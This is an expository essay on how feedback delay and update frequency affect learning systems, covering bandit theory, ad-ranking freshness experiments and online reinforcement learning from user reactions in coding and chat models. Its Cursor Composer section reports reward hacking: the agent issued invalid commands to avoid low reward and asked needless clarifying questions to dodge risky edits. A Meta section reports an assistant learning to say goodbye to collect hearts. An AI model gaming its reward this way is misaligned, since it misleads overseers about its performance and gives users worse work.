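Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the effect of delay depends on whether the rewards are stable. If rewards are random but their averages never change, delay adds at most a fixed amount to the regret, which is the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. With two options, that amount is the gap between their average rewards multiplied by the largest number of results the learner is waiting for at once. Late results are still accurate, so the learner loses extra reward only while waiting for them. If each result arrives 99 users late and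 the gap is 0.1, the delay adds at most 9.9 to the regret, whether the product has 10,000 users or a million.

In the adversarial case, rewards may change in any way at all, so old results can mislead. Joulani and colleagues handled this by running several copies of a learner in turn. With a delay of *d* rounds, they used *d* + 1 copies, so that each copy's last result had arrived by its next turn. No copy has to wait, but each one learns from only a small share of the data. For a typical learner, whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T, the total is proportional to:

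(d + 1) × √(T/(d + 1)) = √(d + 1) × √T

A delay of 99 rounds therefore multiplies the regret by √100, or 10. With two options and 10,000 users, the regret rises from about 141 to 1,414, ignoring constant factors.

Joulani and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove such a large penalty was unavoidable for bandits, and later work reduced it. In *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016) used a single learner that updates whenever a result arrives. With K options, its regret is about √((K + d)T), compared with √((d + 1)KT) for the earlier method. This lowers the regret of 1,414 to about 1,005. With 100 options, regret falls much further, from 10,000 to about 1,411. It would be 1,000 without delay, so delay matters less when the learner already needs many rounds to try every option.

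Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* that delay adds to regret rather than multiplying it in both the stochastic and adversarial cases, but the added regret keeps growing with the number of rounds only in the adversarial case. There it is about √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. If each result arrives 99 rounds late, the added regret is about 995 after 10,000 rounds and 9,950 after a million.

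A learning algorithm doesn't need to be told in advance whether rewards are stable. Schlisselberg and colleagues' algorithm starts by treating rewards as stable. It occasionally retries options it has rejected, and switches to a more cautious method if their rewards have changed.

AI developers face both kinds of problem. Users will want correct arithmetic next year as much as they do today, so late feedback about arithmetic remains useful. People trying to get around a safety filter keep changing their methods, which makes quick feedback about filters more valuable. Even the fixed loss from a delay can add up, because it recurs each time a developer chooses between versions. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day and the worse version disappoints users in an extra 2% of them, a 30-day delay could cause up to 600,000 extra disappointing conversations each time.

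### A few well-timed updates

Some learners can update only occasionally, after collecting a batch of results. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, studied this case with clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat a group of patients together and use the results to plan treatment for the next group. Their method gives each of two options to half of the first batch. If one is clearly better, everyone gets it from then on. Otherwise the test continues with the next batch, and the final batch gets whichever option has the higher average result.

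With M batches and T people in total, the worst-case regret is roughly:

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which grow very slowly. Apart from those, no method with M batches can guarantee lower regret. The table gives the result for a million people.

| Batches | Updates | Power of T | Approximate worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
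| 3 | 2 | 4/7 | 2,680 |
| 4 | 3 | 8/15 | 1,580 |
| 5 | 4 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| One per person | Constant | 1/2 | 1,000 |

The number of batches needed to come close to constant updating grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of people. It is about four for a million people and about five for a trillion.

The timing of the updates matters as much as their number. With five batches and a million people, the first update should come after one or two thousand people and the last after hundreds of thousands. A small first batch limits how many people get a very bad option. The later batches are larger because it takes more data to separate nearly equal options, and choosing the wrong one of those makes little difference to each person. With five equal batches, 100,000 people would get the worse option before the first update, however bad it was.

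Fewer updates can save years when results are slow. Perchet and colleagues give the example of a trial that measures outcomes six months after treatment. The trial would take a year and a half on their schedule, but could take 56 batches and 28 years with UCB2, a standard bandit algorithm. UCB2 usually had lower regret in their simulations, but in one set with 10,000 to 40,000 participants, their method did better with five batches than UCB2 did with about 50.

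These results assume two options with stable average rewards, independent outcomes with few extreme values, and a learner that knows T in advance. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the analysis to any number of options. A handful of batches is still enough for a good worst-case guarantee. Taking full advantage of cases where one option is clearly better requires the number of batches to grow with log T, which is about 14 for a million people.

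A developer that releases on a regular schedule to a steady number of users is using equal batches, which are inefficient. It would do better to show each new version to a small share of users first, quickly check how it performs, and then expand. The theoretical results on batching therefore support getting the first feedback early more than updating frequently throughout. But if users' needs change during the long later batches, the developer would be slow to notice.

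### Why long tasks can need more deployments

Reinforcement learning extends bandit problems to cases where each action changes the situation that follows, as when an AI agent edits a program and then has to work with the edited version. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, proposed counting how many times a learner changes the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it uses to collect data. Collecting a million steps of data takes ten deployments if the learner uses each policy for 100,000 steps, but a million deployments if it changes its policy after every step.

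A method called BREMEN learned to control simulated robots in 5 to 10 deployments. After each deployment, it used the data to model how the robot moves, then trained a policy on those models. It kept each new policy fairly close to the last, because the models were unreliable in situations the robot had never been in. A standard method called SAC needed at least 100,000 deployments but substantially less data, so BREMEN in effect used more data to reduce the number of deployments.

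That exchange has a limit. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved that some tasks need more deployments as they get longer, even when each deployment collects a large batch of data. For a task with H steps, in which *d* numbers describe each situation and action, they found these minimums, leaving out constants:

- *d* × H deployments, if each deployment uses a single policy with no randomness
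- H ÷ log_d(N × H) deployments, if the learner can mix policies at random and makes N attempts at the task per deployment

The second minimum exists because a learner can't study the later steps of a task until it can get through the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues compare this to a medical treatment with several stages, where patients may drop out if the first stage doesn't work, and the doctors then learn little about the next. More data helps only slightly. With *d* = 10, making ten times as many attempts lets each deployment reach about one step further.

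A bandit problem has only one step, which is why so few updates can be enough. AI agents that work on software for hours are closer to the long tasks, so they should benefit more from extra rounds of learning. But those rounds don't have to be public releases. Huang and colleagues note that the minimum number of rounds could fall if the learner can start from a wide range of situations. A developer can arrange this by saving half-finished projects and having an agent continue them. The proofs also concern the hardest tasks in a simplified family, while a base model can already make some progress on many real tasks.

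### Faster cycles and noisier results

A shorter development cycle leaves less time to collect data. Suppose a developer gets 1,000 ratings a day and runs A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions of a product and compare the results. If *n* people rate each version and a share *p* of them are satisfied, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about:

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

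The 2.8 comes from two common standards, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If *p* is one half, the smallest improvement that a 180-day test with 90,000 ratings per version can detect is 0.66 percentage points. For a 45-day test with 22,500 ratings per version, it is 1.3 points. The shorter test gives the developer four times as many cycles, but the smallest detectable improvement doubles because each cycle has a quarter of the data.

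Whether this is a good exchange depends on how many ideas the developer has available to test. The table compares one 180-day test of one idea with separate 45-day tests of four equally good ideas.

| True improvement | Chance that a 180-day test detects it | Chance that a 45-day test detects it | Average number detected in four 45-day tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Over 99% | 99% | 4.0 |
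| 1 point | 99% | 56% | 2.3 |
| 0.5 points | 56% | 18% | 0.7 |

The four short tests find more improvements in every row, even though each one is less reliable. This benefit depends on the developer having four good ideas to test, and with only one, it should run the longer test. Running four tests also creates four times as many chances for a useless change to look like an improvement by luck.

Short cycles are less likely to reveal rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations and the developer sees 1,000 conversations a day, the developer has an 83% chance of seeing the fault at least once in 180 days but only a 36% chance in 45 days.

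### When waiting for users is only part of the cycle

The calculation above assumes that the whole cycle consists of collecting data. In practice a developer also has to build and train the next version. If waiting for user feedback takes 60 days of a 180-day cycle, instant feedback would shorten the cycle to 120 days, and the developer could complete at most 1.5 times as many cycles (180 ÷ 120).

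Shortening the wait can do more harm than good, because it gives the developer less time to collect data. Suppose the developer cuts the wait from 60 days to 15, still with 1,000 ratings a day. The cycle falls from 180 days to 135, which allows a third more cycles. But the chance of detecting a one-point improvement falls from 69% to 23%. If each cycle tests one such improvement, the developer finds an average of 0.31 every 180 days instead of 0.69. Four-point improvements are easy to detect with either wait, so the developer finds a third more of them.

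More users would solve the noise problem, because with a million ratings a day, even a 45-day test could detect an improvement of about 0.04 points. So for the most popular chatbots, the time needed to build and train models probably limits progress more than noise in the average rating does. Noise is a bigger problem for small developers, and for large ones when they study specialized tasks or rare failures.

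### The economics of learning from use

In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, a reprint of a 1962 paper, Arrow (1971) wanted to explain progress by experience rather than by the passage of time, and called trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance". One of his examples came from the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright, who found in 1936 that the labor needed to build the Nth airframe of a given type was proportional to N^(−1/3). Each doubling of the total number built therefore cut the labor per airframe by about 21%.

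The result of applying a rule like this to AI would depend heavily on what counts as experience. If experience is measured in conversations, a developer with steady traffic gains the same amount in a year whether its cycles last 45 days or 180. If it is measured in versions built, the shorter cycles give the developer four times as much. At the airframe rate, that would cut the labor per version by 37%, though there is no particular reason to expect AI to follow the same curve.

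Geanakoplos writes in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that Arrow concluded people learn from solving new problems, not from repeating old ones. An AI developer may therefore learn very little from a million more requests to summarize an email. It could learn more from a new version that people can use for unfamiliar work, which is a reason to release often if each release does something new.

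Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, adapted this kind of model to companies that improve their products with customer data. In classic learning by doing, experience lowers a company's costs. In their model it makes the product more valuable to customers:

value to a customer = value without learning + f(number of past customers, up to a limit)

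The function *f* never falls as the number of customers rises, but past the limit, more customers don't improve quality. A company that gets feedback sooner would reach the limit sooner, but the limit would stay the same. Faster feedback would then give it a temporary lead in quality, and a slower company with the same *f* could eventually catch up.

The temporary lead can still decide who wins the market, since a better product attracts more customers, who supply more data. In the basic version of the model, a company that wins one period wins all the later ones. But a rival with less data can overtake it if that rival has more to gain from future data, because it can then afford to charge less. Customers who switch also take their future data with them, so one company's faster learning may come partly from data a rival would otherwise have had. A company's competitive advantage is therefore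 a poor measure of how much AI as a whole improves because of faster feedback.

How soon learning levels off varies by product. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright point out that a smart thermostat quickly learns what temperatures its owner likes, so more data soon adds little. A moderate amount of driving data might make a driver-assistance system 90% accurate, but reaching 99.99% takes far more data and is worth far more, because the remaining errors can kill people. Speech recognition needed training on each user's voice until developers could train it in advance on existing recordings.

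Language models resemble speech recognition in this respect, because most of their knowledge comes from the base model. For everyday writing, the gains from user feedback probably level off early. Models probably have much more to learn from feedback on long agent tasks and rare failures, but short cycles with little data work worst in these cases.

The bandit models fit best when a developer is choosing between options that already exist, such as two finished versions or two settings for a filter. They don't cover how to invent a better option, which is most of the work of building a new AI model. Developers can also get feedback without users, for example by running a program to see whether it works. Faster feedback from customers adds less where such tests are reliable.

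All these models also assume that the reward measures what the developer wants. If users give high ratings to flattering answers, a developer that responds to ratings faster will make its AI more flattering sooner.

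## Experiments that varied how quickly a system learned from its users

Recommendation and advertising systems give the most direct evidence on whether a shorter feedback delay helps. People click on an ad or ignore it within seconds, and a company can freeze one copy of a model, keep training another, and compare the two. The fresher copy generally performs better, as theory predicts for tasks in which the right answer keeps changing. But most of the measured gains are small, and a company has to keep updating its model to maintain them.

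### How quickly a frozen model gets worse

Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *X-split Argus*, measured the cost of delay for a large model that ranks ads on a service handling roughly 100,000 requests a second. They froze the model, then tested it on single days that began between zero and four days after its last training data. Their measure was normalized entropy:

normalized entropy = average error of the model's predictions ÷ average error from always predicting the overall click rate

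The error measure penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily. A score of 1 means the model does no better than always predicting the average click rate, and lower scores are better. The new model scored 0.7146, compared with 0.7204 for the one it replaced, an improvement of 0.81%. Each extra day of delay reduced its advantage over the production system by about 0.05 percentage points. At that rate the 0.81% advantage would disappear in about 16 days, though the test covered only the first four.

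The company now retrains the model every day on the latest three days of results. Preparing the data and training take time, so the model is still one to two days behind its users. Expanding the parts of the network that read users' histories from six layers to ten improved the score by about 0.25%, as much as training the model five days more recently.

Throughout the test, the frozen model still received each user's latest clicks as input and could respond to them without retraining, so the decline came only from outdated weights. Ignoring recent behavior entirely would probably have caused a larger decline.

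Recommendation models can become less accurate after an hour without updates. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) compared models updated every ten minutes with models not updated for an hour. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Across three datasets, AUC was 0.19% to 2.24% lower without the updates.

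The closest experiment to today's chatbots comes from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, where a language model with 30 billion parameters suggests searches before the user types anything. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Taobao updates this model daily. Taobao first uses the latest records to update a smaller model that predicts clicks. It then trains the language model by reinforcement learning, with the smaller model's predictions as part of the reward. In a ten-day A/B test, these daily updates consistently raised the click rate. However, the updated model also received more training than the one it was compared with, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the data being new.

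### Facebook and ByteDance

Facebook had reached a similar conclusion with much simpler models. Its researchers trained models on one day of ad clicks and tested them on each of the next six days. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports that predictions got worse as the delay grew, and that training daily instead of weekly reduced normalized entropy by about 1%. The choice of model mattered more, as combining decision trees with logistic regression beat either method alone by over 3%.

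Ploshkin and colleagues' model seems to degrade more slowly than Facebook's did. At 0.05 points a day, the decline over six days comes to 0.3%, less than a third of Facebook's figure. This may be partly because their model has access to each user's latest clicks.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, varied the update interval itself in *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took seven days of public data on ad clicks, trained a model on the first five, and divided the last two into 10, 50 or 100 equal parts. The model predicted the clicks in each part and then trained on that part before moving to the next, so more parts meant shorter intervals between updates.

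| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC with no updates |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| About 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| About 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

The gap between the last two columns combines two effects, because the model without updates had seen older data and up to two days less of it. Comparing the rows avoids this problem, because all three updated models trained on the same records in the same order and differed only in how soon the new training took effect. Cutting the wait from five hours to one added 0.12 points, and cutting it to 30 minutes added another 0.02. That is roughly 0.03 or 0.04 points for each hour saved, so instant updates would probably have added only about 0.02 more.

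ByteDance also ran a live A/B test on an advertising model. Continuous training raised AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days, at least 30 times the relative gain in the simulation. But the test compared continuous training with batch training, and the paper doesn't give the age of the batch model. The result is good evidence that continuous training helped that product, but we can't use it to estimate how much an hour of delay lowers AUC.

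### Why clicks reward fresh data

Liu and colleagues point out that language and images change very slowly, while a person's interests can change within a minute. The stock of items also changes, and a model has no data on how people will respond to a video made after its training ended. Live streaming is an extreme case, since the item itself changes as people watch. According to *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026), the Chinese video platform Kuaishou trains its live-stream recommender continuously on a 30-second window of data, from about 400 million users a day.

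A company can get some of the benefit of freshness without retraining a model. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) tested filters that remove outdated items from a feed. Over two months, users with the filters engaged positively with the feed 0.26% more than users without them (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.44%) and dismissed 0.16% fewer items. Because the filters worked by changing what the feed could show, better knowledge of users' tastes can't explain these gains.

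Even in ByteDance's system, only part of the model needs constant updating. Most of the model's parameters are entries for particular users and items, which ByteDance updates in the live model about every minute. Liu and colleagues update the rest, a neural network that combines the entries into a prediction, once a day and noticed no obvious loss from doing so.

Frequent retraining isn't always worthwhile. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) cites earlier work in which retraining less often made forecasts both cheaper and more accurate. Some companies save effort by retraining only when they detect that their data has changed, but *When to Retrain* (2026) found that a fixed schedule is more robust when updates take a long time to reach users. For example, if a new model takes two days to prepare, a company that waits to detect a change will keep using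 its outdated model for at least two more days.

### More data or newer data

A system that learns sooner from its users usually also has more data at any given moment. Experiments on search engines help separate the effect of faster learning from the effect of more data, because researchers have varied the amount of data without changing its age.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine that has since closed. In April 2020, Cliqz ran the same algorithm with 12 amounts of past click data, from 0.1% to 100% of its records. It reduced every count in proportion, so a link with ten past clicks had five at the 50% level and none at the 1% level. People then rated a sample of the results on a seven-point scale without knowing where they came from.

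For popular queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74% of searches, quality was much lower and was still improving when Cliqz used all its data.

Faster updates would not have helped Cliqz much with those rare queries. Queries in the rarest group, which accounted for 56% of searches, each came up about once a week. Even a search engine that learns from every click within a minute would get only about one new record a week for such a query, unless it could learn from similar ones. More users would bring in those records sooner.

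The benefit of more data also shrinks as data accumulates. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, followed 43,991 queries that were new to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, for up to a year. They measured how often people clicked on the top result. People who search for a news story on the first day may behave differently from people who search a month later, so the researchers counted only the changes in click rate that occurred because Bing replaced its top result.

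Each doubling of the number of past searches raised the click rate by roughly half a percentage point. On that basis, giving Bing all of Google's data would raise its click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Allcott and colleagues consider this estimate more speculative than the rest of their study, partly because new queries rarely become as common as those Google has the most data on. Two earlier studies of other search engines found gains of a similar size.

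The same relationship gives a rough estimate of the effect of delay when the right answer is stable. If a search engine has a year of records for a query, learning a day late means working with 364 days of data instead of 365. That difference is about 0.004 of a doubling and would lower the click rate by around 0.002 percentage points. For a query about a breaking news story, the missing day could contain nearly all the useful information.

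Older records may be of little use for many searches. In an earlier study, Chiou and Tucker found little evidence that search became less accurate when search engines, under pressure from policymakers, began deleting their logs sooner. Losing access to a much larger company's data can do more harm. In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) ran an experiment in which a smaller Chinese search engine stopped using the market leader's data for some users. According to Klein and colleagues, the click rate on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%. Because the experiment removed old and new data together, it doesn't show the value of getting data quickly.

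Language models can reduce the amount of user data a company needs. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026), a recommender built on a language model, used about one-fortieth as many labelled examples in its second phase of training as the existing system, but ranked titles about 1.6% better in offline tests. In a live A/B test, the gain on Netflix's main measure was only 0.006%, though Netflix considers that meaningful at its scale.

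### What faster software releases have done

Software companies shortened their release cycles well before AI developers did. In 2011 Mozilla moved its Firefox browser from major releases about a year apart to one every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions from before and after the change. Developers fixed bugs faster under the new schedule, and users didn't encounter significantly more bugs after a release. But crashes tended to happen sooner after the user opened the browser. Mozilla changed the schedule for everyone at once, so other changes at the company could explain some of these differences.

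More recent evidence comes from DORA, Google's research program on how teams build and deliver software. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. According to RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, the survey found that teams that used AI more tended to deliver more changes. DORA had found the opposite the year before. In both years, teams that used AI more also tended to have more instability, meaning that more changes caused problems that needed fixing.

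More instability cancels part of the gain from speed. Suppose a team goes from 20 changes a month to 30, while the share that fail rises from 10% to 20%. The team ships 50% more changes, but successful changes rise by only a third, from 18 to 24. Failures triple from two to six, and repairing them takes time away from new work. DORA's survey can't establish that AI caused the instability, because teams under pressure to ship quickly may also be the most eager to adopt AI.

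### From changing tastes to general ability

In the advertising experiments, fresher data mostly keeps a model from becoming outdated. At Ploshkin and colleagues' rate of decline, cutting the delay from four days to one would improve predictions by about 0.15 percentage points. If the delay stayed at one day, the benefit would still be about 0.15 points a year later. Performance therefore improves only once, and faster progress would require gains that build on each other.

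Xu and colleagues' results from Taobao help show what a language model learns from users and what it had learned beforehand. The researchers checked how often each model's suggestions matched the product categories and exact queries in real users' behavior.

| Model | Trained on Taobao's records | Category matches | Exact query matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao's existing search-suggestion model | Yes | 20.0% | 1.0% |
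| GPT-5.1 | No | 33.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 34.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | No | 30.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-30B after Xu and colleagues' training | Yes | 47.0% | 7.5% |

Without any of Taobao's records, the general-purpose models were much better than the existing system at predicting what kind of product a shopper wanted, but worse at predicting the exact query. Training on the records made Qwen3-30B about 1.5 times as good at predicting categories and about 34 times as good at predicting exact queries. Most of its ability to predict categories therefore came from its earlier training on text, while its ability to predict exact queries came almost entirely from users.

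Faster feedback should therefore help a general-purpose model most with things that change, such as news, prices and the latest version of a programming tool. The click experiments give much less reason to expect faster feedback to speed up progress in stable subjects such as mathematics.

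## Language models trained on feedback from people using them

Some companies now use people's reactions to train the language models that write answers and code in their products, in one case as often as every five hours. In published experiments, this training usually increased whatever reaction the company rewarded. The evidence that it made the models more capable in general is much weaker.

To train a model on user feedback, a company logs the model's response, the conversation or code around it, and what the user did next, such as accepting the response, rephrasing the question or clicking a thumbs-down. It converts the user's reaction into a reward and trains the model to produce responses that get higher rewards. If the new version passes the company's tests, it is released, and users' reactions to it become the data for the next round. When few users react, the company can train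 a reward model to predict their reactions, then use the predictions to score responses that no user has seen.

### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trained Tab's model on those choices. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. Its unwanted suggestions interrupted people's work.

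A simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model gets the most reward by making no suggestion when its chance of success is lower than that. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further edits elsewhere in the code. In 2022, GitHub's rival product, Copilot, used a separate filter to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead changed the model itself so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions.

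Cursor's training method, known as a policy gradient, works out each update from the model's own recent suggestions:

direction of update = average of (reward × direction that makes the suggestion more likely)

The average is accurate only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so the data becomes outdated whenever an update changes the model. Quick feedback is therefore useful here even if users' tastes never change. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update.

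The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor didn't describe an A/B test, so other changes between the two models, or in how people used them, could explain part of the difference. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 25 of the new model's 79 in the same situations, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54. The model seems mostly to have learned when to suggest nothing, which makes the tool less distracting but isn't evidence that the model writes better code.

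### A new coding agent every five hours

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method on Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands for users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's work with the current version, converts their responses into rewards, and updates the whole model. It then tests the new version to check that it hasn't become worse, and releases it. The rewards are so noisy that each update needs a large batch of data.

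In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor didn't say which version the control group used or how long the tests lasted, so we can't calculate a rate of progress per cycle from these figures. Cursor used benchmarks only to catch declines, and reported no benchmark gain from this training.

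Composer also found ways to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding any attempt that included an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the low reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

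Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating in real use than in a simulation, because real users complain, while a simulation only records a higher score. This is true of faults that users notice, but they may not notice that a model asks too many clarifying questions, since they may welcome each one. Cursor found the excess through its own monitoring.

Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks, which will make feedback less frequent but clearer, because users will judge finished work. If an agent works for eight hours before anyone looks at the result, a five-hour training cycle will end before anyone gives feedback on that task. Feedback could therefore take longer to arrive even as training gets faster.

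### Meta's character chatbots

The longest published record of this kind comes from Meta, whose users can create and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. After the public launch, Meta released eight of them between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month.

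Users supplied the conversations, but paid annotators did most of the judging. Meta sampled recent chats, asked annotators which of two possible responses was more engaging, and trained a reward model on their choices. It used signals from users, such as a thumbs-up or a decision to keep chatting, only to help select training examples.

Meta ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version against the one already in use. "Breadth" measured how regularly people used the characters, and "depth" measured how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions raised both measures, by as much as 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Some of the improvement came from new features, such as letting users ask for images, which raised breadth by 1.7%.

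One of Meta's experiments comes close to testing the value of fresh feedback for a chatbot. The researchers trained two copies of a model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on newer conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth. This supports Cursor's view that a model learns most from its own recent behavior, though a more engaging chatbot isn't necessarily more capable.

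The reward model also needed new data. A model trained on data up to mid-November 2024 matched annotators' choices 73% of the time on the November batch, but only 62% on a batch from late December (guessing would have scored 50%). Adding the December data raised accuracy on that batch to 74% without making the model worse on older batches. So the older data was still valid, but it didn't cover everything in the new conversations.

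On user conversations, the reward model scored the twelfth version's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate so far. But in the A/B test, engagement breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis. Meta concluded that it had trained the chatbot too hard on a reward model that was unreliable for such unusual responses. It has since aimed to keep that rate below 65%, and the next three versions raised engagement again.

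General benchmarks provide no evidence that the process made the model more capable. The seventh version, the last before launch, scored lower than the Llama model it was built from on all eight published tests. It got 50.5% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with Llama's 68.0%, and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 86.0%. This decline shows that training for engaging conversation can reduce general ability. Nie and colleagues don't report these scores for later versions, so the effect of live feedback on general ability is unknown.

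### Rewarding hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another Meta team (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained the Meta AI assistant on users' reactions to its replies. Users can put a heart on a reply, but they do so only about once in 1,000 replies. The team trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test.

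| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

Meta's own reward model produced the helpfulness scores, and the main results include no public benchmarks. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, and the model learned to say goodbye. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts sometimes answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes.

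Goodbyes explain little of the 28% rise in hearts, though. If an extra 2.1% of replies contain "bye", and each is twice as likely to get a heart, total hearts rise by about 2%. A more cheerful tone probably accounts for most of the rest, since hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it could do little to make the assistant more accurate.

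Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users often gave a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to the clarifying question that had made it possible, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups favored long answers over questions. The heart-trained assistants also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that reward, while Cursor's agent had asked too many. In both cases, how often the model asked questions resulted from a detail of the reward, regardless of what the user needed.

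### Learning from what users write

A written complaint contains more information than a heart reaction. In WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, about 27% of users' messages gave feedback to get a better answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used these conversations to train a small Llama model in two ways. In one, the model rewrote its answer in response to the user's complaint and learned to prefer the rewrite. In the other, a reward model ranked possible answers using a summary of the user's preferences. For each method, the researchers also trained a comparison model without the information about users.

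| Training | Personalization | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites, no user feedback | 52.5 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with user feedback | 54.6 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards, no user preferences | 52.7 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Rewards with user preferences | 61.0 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

The last two columns show scores on general tests of how well a model follows instructions. Access to users' preferences made answers considerably more personal but changed the general scores by less than one point. Including feedback in the rewrites changed these scores by about one point at most.

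The same study reports a larger gain in reasoning, with the average score on four benchmarks rising from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users in that experiment were simulated, and they pointed to the faulty step in mathematical solutions that human experts had already checked. The study compared the trained model with the original model, not with one given the same training without feedback. The result suggests that accurate criticism can improve reasoning, but criticism from ordinary users may be less accurate.

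Real feedback needs a lot of cleaning. When Jin and colleagues skipped their quality filter, the gain from rewrites on their user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that some people praise a chatbot for complying with improper requests, so rewarding praise could teach a model to ignore its safety rules.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of complaints helps. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to questions whose original answers had drawn complaints, either using the complaint or from scratch. They then trained two small models on the new answers, using data from two collections of conversations. Including the complaint raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, in three of the four pairings of model and collection, but lowered scores in all four on WildBench,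 which has longer and more complex questions.

The scoring may be partly at fault, since both benchmarks rely on an AI judge. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise answers that real users had criticized. The larger model fixed 89% of the problems when given the criticism and 70% without it, while the smaller model fixed 53% and 26%. They then took the cases in which only the revision based on feedback had fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge to choose the better answer. The judge picked the corrected one just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

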